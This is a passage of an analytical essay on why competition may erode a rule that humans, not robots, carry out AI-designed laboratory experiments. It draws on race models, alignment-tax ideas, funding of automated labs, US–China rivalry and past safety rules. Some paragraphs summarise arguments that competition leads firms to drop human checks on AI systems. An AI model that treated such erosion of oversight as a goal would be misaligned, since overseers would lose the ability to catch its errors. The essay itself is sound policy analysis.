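The two-firm example assumes that neither firm can influence its rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

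The summary reports, however, that when one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In the two-firm example, such a commitment would be useless because the rival does better without the rule whatever the first firm does. But in the Chicago model, speed is a matter of degree, and a firm has less need to hurry when its rival is slower. A human-execution rule might work as such a commitment, especially at a company with no robots to switch to. By the same logic, firms have a selfish reason to support regulation that also binds their competitors.

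*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a shared disaster cannot restrain competitors who make no commitment. If a catastrophe would hurt both competitors equally whoever caused it, it counts the same on both sides of each competitor's calculation and cancels out, leaving only the fear of coming second.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by modeling two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. Both would prefer this to racing if racing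 carried a risk of disaster above roughly 5% a year.

Firms may race even when they both prefer restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Patience and faster safety research both favour pacing.

Restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress, because a cheater can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy made races safer, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival to compete but not to respond when the rival breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for drug companies, which compete in one project after another. However, most drug research carries too little shared risk to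 make restraint self-enforcing.

### Who would pay for the safer option

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra expense, delay and loss of performance that come with making an AI system safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The human-execution rule similarly adds time and wages. Unlike a real tax, though, the rule is voluntary, so a competitor who doesn't follow it gains an advantage.

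The Alignment Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* describes Christiano's two ways of dealing with it: making people willing to accept it or making it smaller. If hiring more technicians reduces the rule's tax to 1.3, the gain from dropping the rule falls from 18 to between 6 and 7, before subtracting their wages.

Customers might cover the rest by paying more for results from experiments that people carried out. In the two-firm example, a premium of about 37% would make it worthwhile for a firm to keep the rule as long as its rival kept it too. If the rival had already dropped the rule, the premium would have to be about 58%, because the firm that kept it would be slower and win less often. With a premium between those figures, each firm would keep the rule if it expected the other to.

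Customers seem unlikely to pay a large premium for chemicals made by hand unless they have a reason other than safety to prefer human work. A chemical that a robot made is no more dangerous to its buyer than the same chemical made by hand. If the rule prevents accidents or misuse, most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. By contrast, people who pay extra for safer cars and baby products are protecting themselves and their families.

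Liability law can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders. For a drug worth $100 million, a firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep the rule if dropping it added more than about $18 million in expected damages. If dropping the rule raised the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the damages from an accident would have to exceed about $1.8 billion. A small company would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it would deter a firm that could pay in full. Compulsory insurance would work better, because the company would have to pay for the risk in advance.

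Dropping the rule could also reduce a firm's accident costs, because a robot can't catch an infection from a dangerous culture or breathe in a toxic solvent. Where the main danger is to staff, a firm has reason to automate both to limit its liability and to keep people safe.

### When dropping the rule benefits everyone

A competitor can gain from dropping the rule without harming society. If both firms in the example use robots, neither gets ahead, but patients get the drug sooner.

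Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, work out when competitors are better off as a group without precautions. In their model of an AI race, a firm that skips precautions moves s times as fast but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Take a short race in which the final prize far outweighs any earnings along the way. If everyone skips precautions, prizes arrive s times as fast, and a share 1 − p of them survive. The group gains when s × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or when

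p < 1 − 1/s

At s = 2.15, the group does better without precautions unless the risk of losing everything is above 53%.

Individual firms have a reason to take even greater risks, because a firm that skips precautions beats a careful rival and takes the whole prize. In Han and colleagues' model, firms tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the behaviour that spreads is the one that does better on average against careful and reckless opponents. A careful firm gets half a prize against another careful firm and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless firm gets a whole prize against a careful firm and half against another reckless firm, both multiplied by s × (1 − p). Carefulness spreads only if ½ is greater than 1½ × s × (1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 84% here.

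| Risk of losing everything | Better for the competitors as a group | What spreads by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Below 53% | No precautions | No precautions |
| 53% to 84% | Precautions | No precautions |
| Above 84% | Precautions | Precautions |

Enforcement helps the competitors only in the middle row. In the top row it makes them poorer, and in the bottom row they would be careful without it. In long races, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, careful firms do better over a much wider range of risks. A company that sells laboratory data every month is closer to that case than a company pursuing a single patent.

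The 53% is so high because the calculation counts only the competitors' gains and losses, and leaves out other people who might catch a disease from a laboratory. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, an extra one-in-a-million risk of death is equivalent to a loss of $10 per person, or $3.4 billion for a country of 340 million. If robots in some field of virology added that much risk, their speed would have to be worth at least $3.4 billion to make up for it. In most of chemistry and materials science, the added risk to outsiders is probably far smaller, and a rule that delayed useful drugs could easily do more harm than good. This is one reason to consider limiting the rule to risky experiments.

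### How people could disappear from the process without a decision

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, argues more generally that competition removes people from any process they slow down. It compares "tool AIs", whose advice people approve and carry out, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves. If a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, removing that person can double its speed, so a firm that keeps people involved loses to one that doesn't. Gwern also describes chess played by teams of people and computers. People at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided more and more games.

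Gwern also argues that agents learn more because they can choose which data to collect. An AI keeps much of this advantage under the human-execution rule, since it still chooses the experiments and only has to wait longer for the results. The argument from speed is also weaker in a laboratory than in trading, because a mouse study takes years whether people or machines run it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agent AIs, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

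*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) explains how competition could lead companies to drop the rule even if none of them calculates what it would gain. Selection requires that competitors differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits spread faster than others. Laboratories would meet these conditions if the automated ones attracted more money and imitators. Hendrycks also expects people to check AI systems carefully at first, then stop for the sake of efficiency after months or years without needing to correct anything. A technician who has never had to refuse an experiment could likewise come to seem an unnecessary expense.

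Selection through funding alone might take a long time. If automated laboratories start with 10% of a field's funding, and their funding grows 10% a year faster than other laboratories' funding, they will have about 43% after 20 years. Imitation could be much quicker. Hendrycks allows that global coordination could stop the process, though such coordination would have to be unprecedented.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can no longer compete. Companies that profit from replacing people could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so even a legal requirement might not last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. For laboratories,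 that means assuming robots will eventually manage the delicate and improvised work they cannot yet do.

The expectation of automation could weaken the rule before robots are ready. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms invest less in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. If students avoid bench work for this reason, skilled technicians will become scarcer and more expensive, and the rule will cost more to keep. If people expected the rule to last, more students would train as technicians because they could count on a career.

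## What companies and governments are doing

Companies and governments are already paying for machines that would let them drop the human-execution rule. That is consistent with competitors gaining from dropping the rule, but a laboratory can also want faster experiments for reasons unrelated to competition.

### Money for automated laboratories

Lila Sciences, founded in 2023, combines AI models with automated laboratories that it calls AI Science Factories. By October 2025 it had raised $550 million, and Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) put its value above $1.3 billion. Lila says in *Announcing Lila's $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) that it wants more instruments under AI control than any other company. Eight months later, it was in talks to raise about $2 billion more, according to Bloomberg's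 *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

Three other start-ups have raised smaller sums. Periodic Labs, which works on materials, raised $300 million (SiliconANGLE, *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI*, 2025). Medra, which programs robots to run biology experiments, raised $52 million (Bloomberg, *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots*, 2025). The newest, the drug-chemistry company Warp Sciences, launched with $215 million (Stanciuc, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, 2026).

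| Company | Field | Total raised | Latest announced round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | Biology, chemistry and materials | $550 million | October 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | Materials | $300 million | September 2025 |
| Warp Sciences | Drug chemistry | $215 million | October 2026 |
| Medra | Biology | $63 million | December 2025 |

The table leaves out unconfirmed rounds, such as Lila's $2 billion. *Periodic Labs*, a page on the technology company tracker TrueUp, cites a March 2026 Bloomberg report that Periodic was raising money at a valuation of about $7 billion.

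The four totals add up to about $1.1 billion. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which uses AI to design drugs, raised nearly twice that, $2.1 billion, in a single round in May. That money will probably lead to more designs to test, which gives laboratories another reason to automate. But the size of the round also suggests that investors don't see bench work as the only thing holding drug discovery back.

AI companies are also becoming more directly involved in laboratory work. Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*).

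Investment on this scale shows what people expect, and they may be wrong. Fortune (2026) values the whole market for AI drug discovery at $3.25 billion, growing about 26% a year, and warns that timelines are long and "finish lines move". Investors can also profit by selling their shares to a more optimistic buyer, even if no experiment finishes sooner.

### What the customers want

Customers' reasons are better evidence, since they pay for the experiments. On 1 December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme in which its researchers will use Lila's laboratories. According to Amazon's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), an AI will suggest each experiment, Lila's robots will run it, and the result will guide the next one. The first projects are on coolants for data centres, lower-carbon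 fuels, packaging coatings and the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers.

Amazon wants speed, but its main complaint is that new materials often pass their laboratory tests and then turn out to cost too much, wear out quickly or be impossible to make in bulk. Amazon will count a material as a discovery only when it works in real use. Robots can shorten the search for a coolant, but they don't shorten the time needed to find out whether it stays stable in a full-sized data centre.

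Amazon has little need to beat rivals to a discovery with this programme, because a better coolant would cut its electricity bill even if another company found the same one that week. Amazon also plans to offer the system to drugmakers, chemical companies and others from the second half of 2027, so it expects to earn money by helping them work faster too.

Medra's customers include Genentech, which signed an agreement on early drug discovery. In a Medra press release, Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the biology research organisation Arc Institute, says AI models produce predictions far faster than researchers can test them and that traditional automation is often too rigid to help. In another, Medra's chief executive, Michelle Lee, says developing a test and tuning its settings often takes months. Medra's newest product therefore designs and refines the test as well as running it, and needs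 robots only to run it.

Some competitors are paying for data that everyone can use. In October 2026, the research organisation Biohub, Meta, Google DeepMind and the US government pooled $1.8 billion for open biology data to train AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, quotes Biohub's Alex Rives as saying there must be "some incentive for commercial players". The money is for data in general, whether people or machines do the experiments. Open data gives no contributor much of a lead, though the companies may still compete hard over what they build with it.

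### What a day's delay costs a drug company

For three decades, drug developers have said that each day of delay costs $4 million to $5 million in lost sales. Tufts CSDD (2025), a university centre that studies drug development, traces the figure to two estimates from 1993, which divided the expected annual sales of a typical blockbuster drug of that time by 365. The centre's study of 645 drugs launched since 2000 found a loss of about $500,000 a day.

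Vendors cite the value of time when they pitch their services, according to an event page by ClinEco and SCOPE Summit. The 1993 figure helps their case because it values each day saved at eight to ten times the new study's average. The new average excludes COVID-19 products and drugs with exceptionally high sales, according to Healthcare Economist's *Time is money* (2024), so a company that expects a blockbuster has more to lose from a delay than the average suggests.

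If half of the 31 days of making and testing molecules is hands-on work, robots can shorten each cycle to 17 days, which saves a drug project 210 days over 15 cycles. To estimate how much the robots would be worth to the project at these prices, we assume that the drug has a 10% chance of approval and that the extra sales come ten years later, discounted at 10% a year.

| | At $500,000 a day | At $4.5 million a day |
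|---|---|---|
| Extra sales if the drug succeeds | $105 million | $945 million |
| Allowing for a 10% chance of approval | $10.5 million | $94.5 million |
| Value today | $4 million | $36 million |

Four million dollars is a good reason to buy some automation, but it would also pay 20 chemists for a year, assuming each costs $200,000. The real value is probably lower, because the $4 million is sales, not profit. It also depends on when the delay happens. A patent normally runs for 20 years from filing, so a delay after filing reduces the sales made under patent, while a delay before filing mostly postpones them.

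Healthcare Economist quotes figures of $55,716 a day for running a large final-stage clinical trial and $7,829 a day for a small first-stage one. Faster bench work doesn't shorten a trial, so the human-execution rule doesn't add to these costs.

The $4 million estimate does not account for competition. Even a company without a rival would want its drug on sale 210 days sooner, so spending on robots is not in itself evidence of a race. A rival increases the possible loss, because the slower company might lose most of the market instead of seven months of sales.

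### Ginkgo's case for spending less on people

Automation might also let a laboratory do more experiments for the same money. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, makes this case in *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He says less than 5% of research spending goes on reagents, and nearly all the rest on overhead such as people, buildings and regulatory work. In an automated laboratory, he says, reagents would make up 90% of the cost, and each dollar would buy ten times as much data.

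Those two figures don't fit together. Take a piece of research that costs $100 today, of which $5 goes on reagents, and suppose automation reduces only the overhead:

| Overhead | Total cost | Reagents' share | Data per dollar, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $100 | 5% | 1 |
| $47.50 | $52.50 | 10% | 1.9 |
| $5 | $10 | 50% | 10 |
| $0.56 | $5.56 | 90% | 18 |

Getting ten times as much data per dollar requires removing about 95% of the overhead, and making reagents 90% of the cost requires removing more than 99%. Robots don't do the regulatory work, and they add overhead of their own, since Ginkgo charges for each robotic cart, service and software. Kelly also says he eventually wants to sell reagents made for automated laboratories, so Ginkgo would profit directly if reagents became the main cost of research.

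The part of the claim about equipment is more believable. Kelly says that instruments at ordinary benches are in use less than 20% of the time and that a shared automated laboratory can raise this to about 70%. Each instrument would then do at least 3.5 times as much work, so a company would need fewer instruments and less space. People working shifts in a shared facility could achieve part of this saving, although the night shift would cost extra.

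Even if automation removed only half of the overhead, a laboratory with robots would get nearly twice as much data from the same grant. That might be a bigger reason for a public funder to drop the rule than finishing first.

### Laboratories that keep people at the bench

Kelly acknowledges that few scientists have accepted this sales pitch. Companies that build robots but do no research of their own have to persuade scientists to try them, and he says scientists usually refuse. He estimates that 99% of laboratory work still happens at the bench. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia partners interviewing him, said "nobody really ever moved to" cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely. Ginkgo now sells such a service, with experiments from $39, and Kelly expects AI to bring in the customers that earlier services lacked.

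One reason for the reluctance is that most scientists don't write code. Even at Ginkgo, where about 50 scientists use the robots for real projects, people twice sent sealed plates to a pipetting machine, which got stuck in the seal. These scientists were experts at handling liquids and were unlikely to make that mistake by hand. Ginkgo now has them describe the experiment in ordinary language, and an AI writes the instructions. If that works, it will remove an obstacle unrelated to the robots' physical skill.

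Spare capacity can speed up work, because a scientist who finds a machine free doesn't have to queue. A laboratory that leaves an instrument unused for four-fifths of the week may therefore still be competing on speed, so the idle instruments don't necessarily count against the fourth premise. Raising an instrument's use to 70% saves money but may lengthen the wait, as it did for the plates that stayed too long in Ginkgo's incubators.

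Drug companies have long had a strong interest in faster chemistry, and many got it without buying robots. Once they have a promising molecule, they often need hundreds or thousands of variants to find one that works better or has fewer side effects. Stanciuc reports that they have long sent this work to Chinese contractors, especially WuXi AppTec, because those firms are cheaper and faster. Competition led these companies to outsource, which they could have kept doing under a human-execution rule as long as the contractors' chemists did the work by hand.

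Warp Sciences wants to bring this chemistry back to the United States in a fully automated laboratory. For now it needs human chemists, who will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while they work so that Warp can train its AI models on the recordings. Kevin Weil, the founder, says AI has not yet transformed chemistry as it has software and mathematics because the models "need to see that data".

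This could weaken a rule that requires humans to carry out lab work. Warp's chemists could comply fully by doing every step by hand, while producing the data that would make it cheap to replace them.

### The United States and China

The Department of Energy runs the main American programme, the Genesis Mission, which began in the White House science office. Kelly says its target is to double the pace of science within a few years. The department plans to train AI models on data its national laboratories already hold, and to build automated laboratories that produce new data for the models. Ginkgo has sold the department 97 robotic carts, and Kelly and Energy Secretary Chris Wright opened the first 18. Kelly says the programme would need much more money to make a big difference, and that Congress will want to see good results first.

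The US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) aims for every experiment to include some autonomy within five years. It paid for its first robot studio out of its own research budget. One team there is building a self-driving laboratory to recover minerals such as lithium, cobalt and nickel from old magnets and industrial wastewater. Another is using robots to study microbes that make useful acids.

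Bob Runkle, who leads this work, says speed is critical now because "American dominance in science, energy, and national security is being challenged". PNNL also points out that US production of critical minerals lags behind that of foreign suppliers. It gives scientific reasons too, such as the number of conditions biologists have to test, which would justify robots even without foreign competition.

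Kelly, a former chair of a US national security commission on biotechnology, says the rival is China. He says that China now publishes more scientific papers than the United States, and that Chinese start-ups supplied more than 40% of the new drugs that large companies bought in a recent quarter, up from less than 5% three years earlier. In his view, the US has to automate "if we're going to keep up in science".

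Some of Kelly's evidence points to a remedy other than automation. He says a first-stage clinical trial takes six months in China and two and a half years in the United States. Closing that gap would save two years per drug, more than three times the 210 days that robots saved in the example above.

His argument about wages is more relevant to the human-execution rule. He says China has as many scientists as the United States, and that they are just as good and cost less, so it gets more research for each dollar. Suppose the handling for an experiment costs $300 in the US and $100 in China, and the reagents cost $50 in both countries. The experiment then costs $350 in the US and $150 in China. If robots reduce handling to $20 in both countries, it costs $70 in either one. Automation would cut the cost to a fifth of what it was in the US and to about half in China.

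A rule that bound both countries would slow their experiments by the same factor but preserve China's cost advantage, so American officials would have a reason to reject it even if they trusted China to comply. However, China may not rely on cheap labour for long. Chinese researchers are also automating, for example at AutoDNA, the AI-run laboratory in Shanghai.

### Governments as investors

Governments also invest in companies and collaborate with them. Lila's investors include IQT, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, and Lila says its new backers believe in its role in "national security and U.S. resilience". Medra has announced a collaboration with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kelly recalls that the US created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so that a rival's technology would never surprise it again.

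Yet the same companies take money from abroad. A subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's state investment authority owns part of Lila. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund joined Isomorphic's $2.1 billion funding round alongside Temasek, owned by the government of Singapore, and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. Britain's investment is in drug design rather than automated laboratories, but it shows that a government can try to benefit from faster science by investing in a company alongside other governments.

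### What rivalry has changed

Officials and executives mention rivals when they explain why they want automated laboratories, as Runkle, Kelly and Lila all do. These statements are weak evidence about motives, since citing a foreign threat helps win funding for almost any project, including ones people already wanted.

Warp Sciences is better evidence that rivalry can change a decision. In June 2026, the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to a list of companies that it says have links to China's military. A judge blocked the move in August, but American drug companies had already seen how suddenly a supplier could become a political problem, and Weil says some also worry about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors. Rivalry therefore seems to have led to automation indirectly, by creating demand for chemistry done in the United States. American chemists cost more, so robots are an obvious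 way to meet that demand at a competitive price.

It is harder to tell whether rivalry with China led the Energy Department to buy 97 carts. The department might have bought them to get more data from its budget even if China had no biotechnology industry. Showing that rivalry made the difference would require a plan from before the rivalry became a concern, or a similar country that faced no such pressure and bought fewer robots.

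President Trump has linked safeguards to rivalry more directly. In early November 2026, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they do not leave the United States far behind China. His remark, which was about AI in general, makes the acceptable level of safety depend on a rival's progress, though it leaves room for safeguards that put the country slightly behind. A rule requiring humans to carry out the lab work in mouse studies, where robots save little time, could easily meet that condition, but the same rule for all of synthetic chemistry might not.

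In a clear case of dropping a safeguard because of a rival, a laboratory would have required people to carry out certain experiments, then lifted the requirement and cited a competitor's progress as the reason. Amazon, Warp and PNNL do not fit that description, because none of them is known to have had such a requirement.

Such a case could also be hard to recognise from outside. Elias Nakouzi, who studies minerals at PNNL, says the team is taking "mundane human interventions" out of experiments completely, though PNNL still wants people to set the goals and direction. Its scientists regard carrying samples to a microscope as a chore, and a laboratory that sees the work this way can give it to a robot without considering whether the person doing it was also a safeguard.

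## Earlier rules that slowed a process for safety

Nobody has documented a laboratory that adopted a rule requiring humans to do the lab work and then dropped it, so there is no direct record of how long such a rule lasts. Other fields have had rules that slowed work or kept people in it, usually to prevent harm. Six examples are human trials before drug approval, the 1974–75 pause on recombinant DNA, the requirement of two pilots in airliners, the limits on automation in US ports, physician checks on AI prescribing in Utah, and human control of weapons.

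The same five questions apply to each rule: how much time or money it took, whom it covered, how anyone could detect a breach, who gained from keeping it, and what happened to it. The six rules serve as contrasts. They can show that a condition mattered in at least one case, but because they are not a random sample, the number that survived is no guide to whether a new rule would survive.

### Human trials before drug approval

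Since 1938, US law has required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before they sell it. At first the FDA usually had 60 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could sell the drug. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for more evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove in controlled studies that a drug works, and to wait for the FDA's approval.

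The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half since the law changed. Other economists blamed the law for only part of the fall, because new drugs had also become rarer in Britain. In the earlier example of an 11.5-year drug project, trials and review take seven years.

The FDA's trial requirement covers anyone who wants to sell a drug in the United States, wherever they developed it, so a foreign company can't win American customers by skipping trials. Breaches are also hard to hide, because companies must submit their evidence and FDA inspectors visit trial sites. Faked data can get through, but a drug with no trials won't be approved, and pharmacies won't stock it.

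Patients gain from the rule, and so do companies whose drugs work. After 1962 the FDA asked outside experts to re-examine about 3,400 products it had already allowed on the market, and roughly 1,000 lacked good evidence that they worked. Removing them left more of the market to companies with better drugs. Approval also persuades doctors to prescribe a drug and insurers to pay for it.

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine severely tested the rule. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people, and claimed to be first. American and European regulators still kept the rule. The FDA waited until December, when Pfizer and BioNTech had results from a trial of about 44,000 people. The two companies saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

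The rule has become more flexible. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, on condition that the company completes further trials afterwards.

Drug trials continue mainly because buyers want the evidence they produce and can't get it any other way. A rule requiring humans to carry out experiments would lack that support, because an experiment done by hand produces the same kind of data as one done by a robot, so the customer gets nothing extra for the wait.

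### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with it, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

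The pause delayed the listed experiments by about seven months. The guidelines then delayed some laboratories much longer, including one in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the human gene, but this work required the highest level of containment. In 1978 the team took its materials to a British government laboratory at Porton Down, where contamination ruined the experiment. Scientists working with the new company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines restricted synthetic DNA far less, and Genentech announced success that September.

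Genentech may have won anyway, but the rule gave it an advantage even though no one broke the rule. Requiring humans to carry out laboratory work could have a similar effect. A laboratory might comply by doing its last few steps by hand and buying everything else ready-made from a supplier that uses robots.

Following the 1974 letter was voluntary. The guidelines were binding on institutions that took NIH money, while companies followed them voluntarily. Detecting violations depended on local safety committees and on scientists in a small community knowing what their rivals were doing. Detection was far from perfect. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was also working on insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, and the public learned of the incident only when the journal *Science* reported it that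 September.

Scientists had their own reasons to support the rules. Policing themselves let them keep control of the details, and if they had done nothing, politicians might have imposed something stricter. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did halt some of the research there for several months, starting in 1976.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments went ahead without causing the harm people had feared. By the early 1980s, most ordinary cloning needed only basic precautions. NIH was still revising the guidelines in 2024. OpenAI's cloning project with GPT-5 used methods developed from the ones that had worried scientists fifty years earlier.

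This is the closest of the six cases to a human-execution rule, because it slowed laboratory research and involved competitors. But in 1974 few laboratories could do the work, and hardly any companies had money at stake. Berg and his colleagues could reach most of the people whose cooperation they needed with a letter. Anyone proposing a similar pause on laboratory robots would have to persuade companies that have already raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build them.

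### Two pilots in every airliner

Until the 1980s, many airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. As computers took over monitoring the engines and other systems, manufacturers designed cockpits for two. Pilots' unions objected, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new aircraft safely, and manufacturers stopped including the flight engineer's seat in new designs.

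The second pilot has been harder to remove. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had been studying the question since 2021. EASA considered letting one pilot rest during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other flew alone, and having only one pilot for the whole flight. The Dutch and German aerospace centres wrote the final risk assessment, EASA's *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025).

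The researchers found that, with current cockpits, a level of safety with one pilot equal to that with two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". They reached the same conclusion about leaving one pilot alone during the cruise, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, which dates the report's publication to 18 June 2025. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the unsolved problems, including a pilot falling ill or asleep with nobody to take over, and the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes.

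Requiring a second pilot costs money but does not slow the flight. If a co-pilot costs $150 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers, the rule adds $1 per passenger per hour of flight. A rule requiring humans to carry out laboratory work also adds wages, but it can double the length of a research cycle too, and a competitor would notice the delay much more than the wages.

Aviation authorities set a minimum crew for each type of airliner, so the requirement applies to every airline that flies it. An airline would find it very hard to break the rule in secret, because cabin crew, mechanics and inspectors can count the pilots even if they have never flown a plane.

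Pilots have an obvious interest in the two-pilot rule, and their unions on both sides of the Atlantic opposed changing it. Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations* mentions the European Cockpit Association, and AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) mentions the Air Line Pilots Association. Passengers also benefit from the rule, and a crash can kill an airline's customers and crew in public. Most laboratory accidents have no such effect on the people who buy the results.

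The rule stays for now. AIN reports that EASA wants more studies and new technology before it recommends any change, while AFM.aero calls the halt temporary and expects Airbus to continue its research. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulators' support, advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for years.

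The requirement for a second pilot probably lasted in large part because the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to change it. They had to show that one pilot was as safe as two, which is difficult when accidents are so rare. No law requires people to carry out laboratory work, so supporters of a human-execution rule would have to show that robots are more dangerous, and they too would have few accidents to learn from.

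### Limits on automation in US ports

American dockworkers kept people in a physical process through bargaining. Their main aim was to protect jobs rather than safety, but the limit they won, like a human-execution rule, restricts how far machines can replace people in moving material.

In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike for three days. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports that they suspended it in return for a 62% pay rise over six years, which would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. The truce depended on the two sides agreeing on automation by 15 January 2025, which they did a week early. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract on 25 February, according to an ILA statement (2025).

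The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", and requires employers to involve the union much earlier when they plan to buy technology, according to Supply Chain Dive. Ports can still introduce partly automated machines, but Fortune's source says they have to hire workers when they do. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports that the union had at first refused to accept even semi-automation.

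No separate price for these limits is available. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* quotes the union's president, Harold Daggett, as valuing the contract at up to $35 billion, but that includes pay and benefits. The International Transport Forum, a research body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If that is true of American ports, the employers gave up little speed by accepting the limits, much like a laboratory that agrees to have humans carry out work that is mostly waiting.

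FreightWaves says the contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports from Boston to Texas, while The Maritime Executive counts about 35 ports from Maine to the Gulf Coast. It doesn't cover the West Coast, where a different union represents dockworkers and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach are already automated. An Atlantic port can survive competition from those terminals because much of its cargo goes to customers nearby. Research isn't tied to a place in this way, because a company can send the instructions for an experiment to a laboratory in another country as a file.

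An employer would find it hard to install an automated crane without workers noticing. The contract also sets up joint union-management committees to oversee partly automated equipment, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), which argues that the union gave away too much. The terms are also public, because the parties filed their settlement with the US government in March 2025 (Federal Maritime Commission, *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*, 2025).

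The limits expire with the contract on 30 September 2030. Until then, the workers whose jobs depend on the limits are the ones who notice breaches, and they can threaten to close the ports when the next contract is negotiated. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also spoke out against port automation in December 2024.

Laboratory workers have less power. They can strike, as about 48,000 academic workers did at the University of California in 2022, mainly over pay, but stopping experiments does not empty shops within weeks. Many laboratory workers are also students who expect to move on to other work, and they may not fight to keep a task they would happily give to a robot.

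### Physician checks in Utah

Utah planned from the start to loosen one of its safeguards. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company to find out whether the rule is still needed. In 2026, the office used this power to let AI systems issue prescriptions that physicians check.

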